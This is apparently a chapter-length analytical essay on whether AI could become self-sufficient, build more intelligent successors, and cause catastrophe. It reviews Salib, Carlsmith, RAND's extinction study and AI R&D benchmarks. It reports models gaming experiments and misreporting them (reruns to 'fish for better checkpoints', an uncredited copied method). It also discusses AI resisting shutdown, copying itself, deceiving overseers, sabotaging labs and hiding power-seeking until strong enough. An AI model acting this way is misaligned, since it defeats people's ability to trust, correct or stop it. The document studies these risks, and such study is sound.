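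Higher closure lets the same supply of imported parts build more factory, but it doesn't remove the need for imports. If closure is c, measured by weight, each tonne of imports is enough for 1/(1 − c) tonnes of new factory.

| Closure | Tonnes of factory per tonne of imports |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 100% | No imports needed |

### The missing chips

Closure by weight can mislead because some essential parts weigh very little. Chips, for example, are a tiny part of a robot's weight, so an industry that made everything except the chips could produce 99.9 per cent of its robots by weight and still be unable to finish one.

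Making chips takes a large industry. The most advanced chips require machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Those machines need extremely smooth mirrors from the German firm Zeiss, which needs its own specialised equipment and materials. A chip plant also uses very pure silicon, gases and chemicals from many other suppliers. An AI that took over a chip plant would still depend on all these companies, and the plant would stop when some filter or chemical ran out.

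On the other hand, chips last for years, and that gives an AI more time than the factory with its eight-month controllers. Suppose there are 10 million suitable chips in the world and 10 per cent of those remaining fail each year. If an AI needs only 10,000 to keep going, it could last for n years, where

10,000,000 × 0.9ⁿ = 10,000

which gives about 66 years. This is generous, since old chips would probably fail faster and the AI would have to collect them and keep them powered. Even so, a shortage of new chips would not stop a small AI population quickly. It would have decades to work out how to make replacements, provided that robots could keep the power on in the meantime.

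The replacement parts need not be as good as today's. A system that could make only old-fashioned chips would run more slowly, as Anthropic's 15 television boxes did when they shared one model, but it could still survive. Self-sufficiency therefore does not require copying the whole of today's chip industry, only a simpler one that can replace its own parts before the old ones run out. Nobody knows how small such an industry could be.

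### How fast could it happen?

Plans for industries of this kind are much older than today's AI. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants" that would build copies of themselves on the seashore out of air, water and soil. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested a solar-powered version for deserts in 1970. Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt worked out a more detailed design for a desert colony in 1995, with small robots running on electrified tracks and a furnace process to extract ten common elements from the topsoil. Nobody has built any of these designs, and Lackner and Wendt didn't fully analyse which materials theirs would need.

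In 2012 the NASA researcher Philip Metzger and three colleagues proposed a space industry that would start smaller, with simple machines and regular supplies from Earth, and make more of its own parts with each generation. In their model it became self-sufficient in 20 to 40 years.

AI on Earth would have some advantages over a lunar outpost. It could start from existing factories, buy whatever it lacked and put millions of copies of itself to work on the engineering. If robots could then build more robots and factories without waiting for human workers, output might grow very quickly. An industry that doubled every year would be about 1,000 times larger after ten years.

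This growth requires every essential input to keep up. Suppose robots can do 95 per cent of the work of making more robots and factories, and the other 5 per cent comes as parts from suppliers whose output grows by 3 per cent a year. After ten years those suppliers produce only 34 per cent more, so the industry can add factories only 34 per cent faster than at the start, however many robots it has. Raising closure to 99 per cent would let the industry build five times as much with the same parts, but growth would then settle back to the suppliers' 3 per cent. Explosive growth can continue only if closure is complete or the suppliers also speed up.

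Tacit skill may be the hardest input to replace. A technician often knows from the sound of a pump that a bearing is about to fail, but has never written down what to listen for. In a small example from the first robot-dog experiment, people could nudge the ball home by hand but couldn't write a program to do it. However, the more experienced researcher did write one, so at least some of this skill can become code. In the second phase of Project Vend, making the model follow a checklist was among the changes that helped most, which is also mildly encouraging for AI.

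One model couldn't connect to the robot, and less than a year later another did so in minutes. If manual skill improves at a similar rate, AI could maintain much of today's equipment quite soon. Factories and power stations take longer to improve than software because a new design has to be built and run before anyone finds out what breaks. So AI will probably become fully self-sufficient well after it can pay for a server, and the delay could be several years to several decades.

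### Would self-maintaining machines exclude people?

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that machinery able to maintain and replace itself would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans, whatever goals it started with. They call this substrate-needs convergence, the substrate being the physical material that a system is made of. Their argument runs as follows:

- Self-sufficient machinery consists of many parts that it keeps repairing, replacing and redesigning.
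- The parts affect their surroundings. Where an effect happens to help a part last or multiply, that part becomes more common.
- Machines and humans need different conditions. People need oxygen, fresh water and mild temperatures, while oxygen and water corrode metal, and making chips involves heat and chemicals that would kill a person.
- The machinery can sense and correct only some of its effects on the world, but selection acts on all of them.
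- Over time, conditions therefore drift towards those that suit machines.

Unlike instrumental convergence, this argument doesn't require a system with a goal. It extends the reasoning about selection among hard-to-delete programs to mines, factories and the atmosphere. Like the theory of autopoiesis, it starts from systems that produce their own parts, but it concerns what those systems do to their surroundings rather than whether they can think.

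One critic, in an online exchange with Ellen, accepted that the pressure is real but doubted that it must always prevail. He noted that India's Hindu majority has long refused to eat cows, although it could, which suggests that a culture can resist an advantage for a very long time. A society of AIs might likewise keep a rule against harming the biosphere, backed by so many independent safeguards that the rule would break only if all of them failed at once.

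Ellen replied that cows and humans are both mammals that need nearly the same environment and benefit from each other, which would not be true of humans and machines. He also thought restraint would have to be almost universal, because a single group of machines that abandoned it could keep expanding. Engineers can rely on safeguards in an aircraft because its functions stay the same, but learning machinery would keep changing in ways the original safeguards weren't designed for.

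The argument is weakest where it moves from saying that control is limited to saying that it will fail. Ellen is right that no system can track all its effects, but it may not have to. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking every molecule of air, and machinery with the goal of keeping people alive could monitor oxygen, temperature and a list of poisons, and shut down whatever was changing them. Ellen would answer that selection also acts on the monitors, because a factory that evades them gains an advantage, just as a program that avoids deletion does. Whether the monitors could keep up depends on how often such factories arise and how quickly the rest of the machinery detects them, and Ellen gives no figures for either. Other readers told him that he had mostly asserted, rather than proved, that evolution would overwhelm every attempt at control.

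Selection also needs variation, which machines can limit far better than animals can. If a factory checks every copy of its design against the original and misses a change once in a million copies, the first undetected change would take about 1,000 years to appear in a population that makes 1,000 copies a year. This wouldn't stop changes that come from learning, as identical machines can learn different things in different places. But it could slow the drift greatly, and the argument includes no timescale. Ellen dismissed the cow partly because Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, and he wanted to think in terms of millions of years. Machines could evolve much faster than mammals, but if the drift took even a hundredth of that time, people and machines would have at least 10,000 years to notice it and respond.

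## Would an AI build a more intelligent successor?

Landry and Ellen's machines would change slowly, through selection, but an AI that designed a more intelligent successor could make a much larger change in a single step. It would have good reason to do this only if the successor were likely to pursue the same goal, and it might be unable to ensure that. More capable systems may arrive either way, because people already use AI to help build the next models.

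### The intelligence explosion

Good's argument has four steps:

- People build a machine that surpasses them at every intellectual activity.
- Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design a better one than people could.
- The new machine is also better at design, so it can improve on itself in turn.
- The cycle repeats, and machines soon leave human intelligence far behind.

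A better designer may still make a smaller improvement than the previous designer did. An intelligence explosion requires each generation to gain enough ability to make the next gain at least as large. Suppose we could measure ability in points. If the first machine has 100 points and its first redesign adds 10, the second must add at least 10.

| Generation | Growing gains (each 1.5 times the last) | Level gains (always 10) | Fading gains (each half the last) |
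|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 125 | 120 | 115 |
| 3 | 148 | 130 | 118 |
| 5 | 232 | 150 | 119 |
| 10 | 1,233 | 200 | 120 |

With fading gains, each machine is better than the one before, but none passes 120. Which column applies depends on whether designers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so a more intelligent machine may need all its extra ability just to keep making progress at the same pace.

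The length of each redesign also matters. If the first takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the gains would in theory add up without limit within 24 months, even if every redesign added the same amount. In practice, a training run or a new chip factory takes some minimum time, however clever the designer is.

AI companies call the process recursive self-improvement. Fortune describes it as using AI models to design and build more capable ones with little human intervention, which leaves open who decides to do it. Good's argument is also about what a machine could do, so for an intelligence explosion to happen, a person or a machine would still have to start each redesign.

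### What a successor is worth to its maker

The usual reason for expecting an AI to build a more intelligent successor is that intelligence helps with almost any goal. "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will," according to *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It adds that people might not like the changes an AI would choose.

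In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark argued that an AI would want better hardware, better software and a better model of the world, but would also have an incentive to keep its present goals. He compared it to a person offered a brain implant that would raise their IQ but make them want to kill their loved ones. Most people would refuse, even if they wanted to be smarter.

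The two incentives conflict whenever a redesign might change the goal. Suppose the translating agent can finish 600 more pages before its deadline. A successor would finish 1,000 if it shared the goal, and none if it didn't, because it would take over the computer for some other purpose. If p is the probability that the successor shares the goal, it would finish 1,000p pages on average, so the agent should build it only if p is above 60 per cent.

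A successor able to finish 10,000 pages would be worth building if the chance that it shared the agent's goal was above 6 per cent. So an agent with a large task and little to lose should take big risks with its goal. But an agent that also cares about the pages it has already finished has more to lose, because a hostile successor could delete them, and a more capable successor would be harder to stop.

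### Salib's case against self-improvement

In a paper first posted in May 2023, Salib argues that an AI has the same reasons as people to fear a more capable AI. He thinks an AI would find alignment, which means getting a system to pursue its maker's goals, about as hard as people do.

His example is an AI that makes paperclips and builds a better paperclip maker. It could give the successor the same formula that scored its own performance in training. But if the formula credits each machine only for the clips it makes itself, the original has created a competitor that would score highest by taking all the wire.

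A single shared tally would remove the competition, but the original may not care about the tally. Because training rewarded it for bending wire into clips, it may have come to value bending. A successor trained on the same tally might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting instead. The tally would go up, but the original would see the project as a disaster.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and Salib cites an example from a simple game. An AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, apparently because it had learned to value the keys for themselves.

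An AI with a learned goal can't simply copy that goal into a successor, because the goal is spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret. The AI would have to solve that problem before it could safely build a more intelligent successor.

Whether an AI would hold back therefore depends on when it becomes able to improve AI, recognise the danger in doing so, and align the result. Salib considers the different orders in which it could gain these abilities.

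| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align a successor |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without a pause |
| Recognise, improve, align | Holds back until it can align a successor |
| Recognise, align, improve | Holds back until it can do both |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it is able to |

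He expects AIs to become able to recognize the danger of advanced AI first, then to improve AI, and then to align it. Most people can follow the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, only a small number can push AI beyond the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. If AIs acquire these abilities in the same order, progress should plateau at roughly human level, at least if the AIs have any influence over it. If alignment turned out to be easier than he thinks, people would probably solve it too.

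Competition could still force AIs to improve against their wishes, as it does companies. Salib thinks AIs would be better than companies at avoiding this, because there might be only a few of them and they could show one another their code. They might also slow human research by corrupting data and planting bugs. That would prevent an intelligence explosion, but an AI willing and able to sabotage a laboratory would worry many people.

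The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In the model, an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals. To gain power over resources, an AI designed to make paperclips would have to build another AI that specialises in accumulating power. It could not control that AI, so it chooses not to build it. Salib considers the model's assumptions too strong, and his own argument also covers an AI that retrains itself.

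The weakest step in Salib's argument is from recognising a danger to acting on it. He points out that GPT-4 could explain the risks when asked, including the risk one AI poses to another. But a model may explain a risk well on request and never apply the explanation to its own work, just as a model can label an attack as harmful and then carry it out. Salib's prediction concerns systems that plan around their own goals, and a model writing training code at an engineer's request may not have any goal that the next model threatens.

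### Can an agent prove that its successor is safe?

An especially demanding solution would be for the agent to prove that its successor will act well. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent that takes an action only if it can prove the action serves its goal. They asked whether it could build a successor that follows the same rule. They called this "tiling" because each agent approves a successor of the same kind, so the design repeats like tiles across a floor.

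The agent can't check the successor's decisions one by one, because a more intelligent machine will find actions that its maker never considered. The agent therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, the agent has to prove within that system that everything the system proves is true.

In a theorem published in 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that a system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove the statement "if this system can prove X, then X is true" only if it can already prove X. If such a system could prove in advance that all its proofs are correct, it could therefore prove everything, including that 1 equals 2, so no consistent system of this kind can do it.

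The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Suppose systems are ranked by level, and each can prove that the one below it is reliable. An agent on level five can build a successor on level four, which can build one on level three, and so on until the process stops at level zero, after five successors. Each machine might run on faster hardware than its maker, but it could justify fewer actions.

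Later work at MIRI dropped the requirement for proof. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns, over time, to trust its own future probabilities. Language models also act without proofs, so Löb's theorem won't stop one from building a successor. The theorem matters mainly for an agent that requires certainty, because that agent could not fully approve even a successor exactly equal to itself.

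### Small steps, tests and indifference

Without certainty, an agent could limit the danger by improving a little at a time. Suppose each step raises the translator's output by 10 per cent but has a 5 per cent chance of changing its goal, after which it translates nothing. Its average output changes by a factor of

1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045

so the step is worth taking. After ten steps its output would be 2.6 times as high, but the chance that it still wanted to translate would have fallen to 60 per cent. With a 10 per cent risk per step, the factor is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and it should stay as it is.

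Small steps help more if the agent can notice a change in its goals and reverse it. Salib replies that once the goals had drifted, the new version would want to keep the new goals. The agent might learn to stop just before its goals change, but he doubts it could do so without understanding the relevant weights.

Another option is to test the successor before handing over control. Suppose the translator thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the 1,000-page successor shares its goal, so it wouldn't build one untested. If a test passes every successor with the right goal and catches 90 per cent of the others, the probability for one that passes is

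0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 0.91

and handing over the work is now clearly worthwhile. If the test catches only 30 per cent, the probability rises to just 59 per cent, slightly below what the translator needs. The difficulty is that a more capable successor may be better at recognising a test, so the tests would tend to become less reliable as the gains became larger.

An agent could improve itself without changing its goal, by running on faster chips or making copies of itself. Salib objects that learned goals will often refer to the agent itself, because training rewards a system for what it does, not for what others do. If an AI wants to be the one bending wire, its copy would compete with it for the wire. He also thinks getting faster chips might require building a factory, which people could notice. This seems a weak obstacle for an AI that can rent them, though rented chips won't help much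 with problems it can't solve at any speed.

The agent's aversion to changing itself might also be easy to get round. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) suggests that a machine with a "revulsion" to self-improvement could seek the same benefits in ways that don't trigger the revulsion. For example, it might write a separate program to do the difficult thinking and then follow that program's advice. The machine would still have to trust the advice, so it would face the same alignment problem with the new program.

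The most serious reply is that some AIs may have no stable goals to protect. A model that pursues whatever it is instructed to loses nothing when a successor that behaves differently replaces it. Suppose ten AIs could each build a better one, and nine decline because they care about their goals. Unless those nine can stop the tenth, it goes ahead, and the next generation descends entirely from the AI that didn't care. Salib's argument would be right about 90 per cent of the AIs, but a more intelligent successor would still be built.

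### Improvement without an AI that wants it

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that AI could speed up its own development without any AI having a drive to improve itself. In his account, people direct many AI services, each of which performs a limited task, such as writing code, proposing a model design, running an experiment or checking the results. Better services speed up the research that produces the next ones. The improvement comes from the organisation as a whole, so no single system has to plan its own successor.

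A compiler is a program that translates source code into instructions for a chip. For decades, programmers have routinely used a compiler to build its next version, and nobody thinks the compiler wants to improve.

AI has reached the same stage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improved the training of the language models it runs on. People decided which of its algorithms to use. They also checked the designs from AlphaChip, which lays out computer chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes coding at the company moving from people typing code, to people pasting in snippets from a chatbot, to agents writing whole files.

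Salib's reasons for restraint don't apply here, because a service that finishes its task and stops has no stake in the next model. He acknowledges in a footnote that people might improve AI using tools that have no awareness of their own goals. He calls this a serious danger but doesn't count it as self-improvement. Drexler's account is also compatible with an intelligence explosion, since the gains could grow from one generation to the next, as in Good's argument, even with people approving every step.

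The main doubt about Drexler's alternative is whether people will stay in charge of it. If a research programme produces a thousand results a day, people can't examine each one closely, and a company that lets AI choose the next experiment may overtake one that waits for people to decide. Eventually, people could be left only approving plans that nobody has time to read. The services might then have to work together so closely, over such long projects, that they behaved much like the single agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

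### Can AI do the research?

Most of the current evidence is about whether an AI could build a more intelligent successor, not whether it would choose to, because researchers gave the AI its task. Agents have improved quickly at training other models. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports on PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can further train an existing language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6, released within roughly six months of it, scored 23.2 per cent.

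Inventing a new way to train models is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test of this that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and asked them to develop a training method better than a strong existing one. It compared their results with a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper describing that invention.

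On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch compared results after the same amount of time, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that improvement seems to have come from methods the model already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeatedly running nearly identical experiments, which lets a useless method score well by luck. If a method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training) and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. This shows an inclination to get a good score rather than to create a better AI. An agent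 that misreports its experiments would, if anything, slow self-improvement.

Newer models that had probably read the human paper did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the paper's method without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method and gave up after several bad results. So these models had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one, though this is only one task and a model might do better on another.

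*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, tested the judgement that research needs. The team gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that weren't yet public and asked the papers' authors to assess the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. The team attributes the agents' limits to a lack of creativity and judgement, which more targeted training might overcome. Two questions are a small sample, and the papers' authors may have favoured approaches like their own, but the study fits Epoch's finding that agents are much better at building experiments than at knowing which ones are worth building.

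There is far less evidence about whether AI systems want to improve themselves. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) measures models' stated desire to do so by whether they agree with a series of statements, such as that they would perform far better with greater mental abilities. Agreement with that statement is poor evidence of desire, because it only implies that more intelligence would be useful. A chess player can agree that ten hours of practice a day would improve her game without intending to do it. A better test would give an agent an ordinary task and see whether it takes an opportunity to train a stronger model that nobody asked for.

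### How fast is AI research speeding up?

AI can speed up research without inventing anything if it takes over enough of the routine work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure this effect inside a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

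The figure comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Benchmark scores may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration, or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Outsiders can't easily judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

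METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this to a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone, or roughly 2^0.8. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times and AI's share is the same, AI alone gives a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

A doubled pace is compatible with Epoch's poor results, because most of the work in AI research isn't invention. But the parts that AI can't do limit the speed-up. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast and leaves the other 20 per cent unchanged. A project that took 100 days would take 8 + 20 = 28 days, so research would be about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so research couldn't become more than five times as fast until AI also took over some of the rest.

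OpenAI has warned of a limit of this kind, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It said that tasks that resist automation could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time, and that computing power could become more of a constraint as other limits ease. Its researchers were nevertheless running a record number of experiments per person in August 2026. This evidence again concerns ability and the decisions of the people running the experiments.

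Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think AI will soon take over the rest. In November 2026 all of them forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast is about ability, and it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, such as company limits on using AI for AI research.

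The group's forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. To predict when AI will automate coding, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) subtracts 1 from the current speed-up and extrapolates how quickly the remainder doubles. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast today and the remainder doubles every six months, the speed-up reaches 2, 3, 5 and 9 times over the next two years. The method therefore assumes the pattern in the growing column of the table. If the remainder instead rose by 0.5 every six months, the speed-up after two years would be only 3.5 times.

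METR's estimate can't yet distinguish between these cases. A company that starts improving its models twice as fast as before, and stays at that pace, has level gains at a higher rate. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising, so the evidence to look for is a company that was twice as fast in 2026 becoming three or four times as fast in 2027. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities involved are also getting harder to measure, which could make such a rise difficult to detect as it happens.

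## How do these activities lead to catastrophe in the arguments?

In arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, people also lose their means of correcting or stopping the systems they have built, and each activity threatens a different one of those means. A company that improved its models faster every year would not harm anyone by that alone.

People can now retrain or switch off an AI system that goes wrong, but a system that preserves itself would try to prevent both. If a system runs only on its developer's servers, people can stop it by shutting those down. If it has copied itself to other machines, they would have to find and shut down those too. AI also needs people to keep the power on and replace broken parts, so they could stop it by refusing to work, but that would not stop a self-sufficient system. People are still better at many of the skills that a struggle for control would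 require, from running a business to repairing a pump, though a more intelligent successor could surpass them.

If an AI could no longer be shut down in one place, governments would be left with drastic options. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three ways they could respond to a dangerous AI that had already spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse from high in the atmosphere, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools sent against the rogue system. The first two would also cut off hospitals, banks and water companies.

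### Why one activity is not enough

Each of these activities can be harmless on its own. If an agent deletes a shutdown script but runs on a single server, its operators can unplug the server. Thousands of copies of a translation program are useful as long as they stop when told to. NASA's lunar factory would have been more valuable the longer it could run without people, and AI companies are trying to build more capable models that do what their users ask.

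In these arguments, catastrophe requires a combination of activities and a goal that conflicts with what people want. Self-preservation and spreading would make a system hard to remove, but computer worms are hard to remove too, and none has come close to taking over a country. To take control from people, the system would also have to outwit everyone trying to remove it. To kill everyone and keep running, it would have to be self-sufficient as well, because a system that relied on people to maintain its power supply would soon stop without them.

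The order in which a system gains these abilities also matters. An agent that resisted shutdown before it could copy itself would probably lose, and its developers would learn from the attempt. If it first became skilled enough to foresee this, it might wait until it could copy itself.

### Carlsmith's argument about power

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out one of the most detailed versions of the argument. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives six premises about what will happen by 2070, with a rough probability for each:

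1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power over people would help. (65 per cent)
2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems. (80 per cent)
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use. (40 per cent)
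4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage. (65 per cent)
5. This will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power. (40 per cent)
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, which means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. (95 per cent)

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5 per cent, an estimate Carlsmith raised to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He calls the figures unstable. When he put in low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

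The activities first appear in premise 3, as tendencies that developers fail to remove, and in premise 4 systems act on them. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include resisting shutdown or retraining, making backup copies and training new AI systems. In premise 5, copies and successors matter because they let a system do more. Self-sufficiency would help there too, but Carlsmith doesn't require it, since a system could get people to work for it by paying, persuading or threatening them.

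He distinguishes power-seeking from ordinary harmful mistakes with the example of an AI that runs an electricity grid. Because of a flaw in its goals, it supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This could do serious damage, but engineers can fix it. The fault would be far more dangerous if the AI also broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or stopped the engineers from taking it off the grid.

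Most objections to instrumental convergence apply to premises 3 and 4, because they dispute the claim that systems would seek power unless something prevented it. A reader who accepts those objections can lower the probabilities of those premises. Another reader might think that AI progress since 2021 has made the first two premises nearly certain and set both to 100 per cent, which raises the total from 5 to about 10 per cent if the other figures stay the same.

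### Multiplying the premises

Suppose a simpler argument has four premises: an AI resists correction, copies itself beyond its developer's reach, can run without people, and surpasses them in skill. Someone thinks each has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If they are independent, like four tosses of a coin, the chance that all four are true is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

or about 6 per cent. But if a single cause would make all four true, and without it all four would be false, the chance is 50 per cent.

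The truth is probably somewhere between. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that developers build highly capable agents with long-term goals. If they do, each premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and if they don't, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each premise is still 50 per cent likely overall, but the chance that all four are true is

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.33

Multiplying still gives the right answer if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Here, the first premise has a probability of 50 per cent. The second rises to 82 per cent given the first, the third to 89 per cent given the first two, and the fourth to 90 per cent given the first three. The product is again 33 per cent. Using 50 per cent for all four premises would be wrong because it ignores how they depend on each other.

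The difference matters most when part of the argument turns out to be true. If an AI did start to resist correction, someone who treated the premises as independent would put the chance that all four are true at 12.5 per cent, while someone who assumed they shared a cause would put it at 66 per cent.

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities is meant to assume that the earlier premises are true, but he warns that people find it hard to imagine this fully. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding steps lowers the total. A person who never goes above 90 per cent can't give a ten-step argument more than 35 per cent. As a check, Carlsmith regrouped his argument into three premises and again got about 5 per cent, though he admits he was already used to the original figures. He also treats his total as a lower bound, since AI could take power even if one of the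 premises were false. For example, someone might build such a system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive.

### RAND's argument about extinction

Carlsmith's catastrophe is a permanent loss of power, which people could survive. RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked in 2025 whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. To test this, the team analysed how an AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change to wipe people out. In the process, it identified four things that the AI would need:

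1. It has the objective of causing human extinction.
2. It can control the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
3. It can survive and operate without human maintainers.
4. It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide what it is doing for long enough.

The RAND team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, but did not estimate how likely an AI is to have them all.

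Self-sufficiency is the third requirement. Self-preservation and replication could help an AI survive long enough to finish a plan, and a successor might have the skills for the second and fourth requirements, but none of these is a separate requirement.

The three methods differ in how close they could come to killing everyone. Detonating the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would be an enormous disaster but would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of engineered diseases could kill even more people, but some communities would isolate themselves. The third method, releasing a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, could leave nowhere on Earth fit to live. People make a greater mass of plastic than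 that each year.

The disease scenario shows most clearly why self-sufficiency is on the list. After the first wave, the AI would have to hunt for survivors on islands and in remote valleys when nearly everyone who maintained its power stations was dead. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reports that the RAND team thought the infrastructure AI now relies on would almost certainly have shut down by then.

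The third requirement is harder to apply to the gases, because they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years and the heating would continue after the AI had stopped. An AI that didn't care about its own survival might therefore need people only until it had released enough gas. The Sociable's list of minimum capabilities for this scenario doesn't include operating without people.

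Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI that had already taken control would not need to hurry. It could order some people to make weapons and use them against the rest. People could keep its machines running in the meantime, so it would need to be self-sufficient only at the end. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes the loss of control that Carlsmith's first five premises try to establish.

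The first requirement, that an AI has the objective of causing human extinction, is also less restrictive than it sounds. An AI could adopt extinction as an instrumental goal if people kept interfering with its plans. Landry and Ellen's self-maintaining machines wouldn't need the objective, since they would gradually make the Earth unfit for people, much as humans have wiped out other species by clearing their habitats. RAND would presumably answer that humans are much harder to wipe out by accident than a bird species that lives on one island.

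### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind these arguments. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. But they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and think people can limit how much power a system gets. An operator can restrict an AI's access to what its task requires, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically.

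They also expect dangerous systems to fail early. If someone told a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone let it run a factory.

This would weed out systems that misbehave from the start, but it might not catch one that behaves well while it is weak. Carlsmith points out that an AI with long-term goals could have good reason to cooperate for years after its release, until seizing power was worth the risk. To do this, it would have to know a good deal about its situation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore includes the separate condition that some systems know whether they are in training or in use. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

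Human error can also defeat the controls, as a configuration error did in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. The damage was limited, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can usually contain such failures. The main dispute is over how well that view holds for much more capable systems.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy and that control can be enough without alignment. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI may stop resembling earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first.

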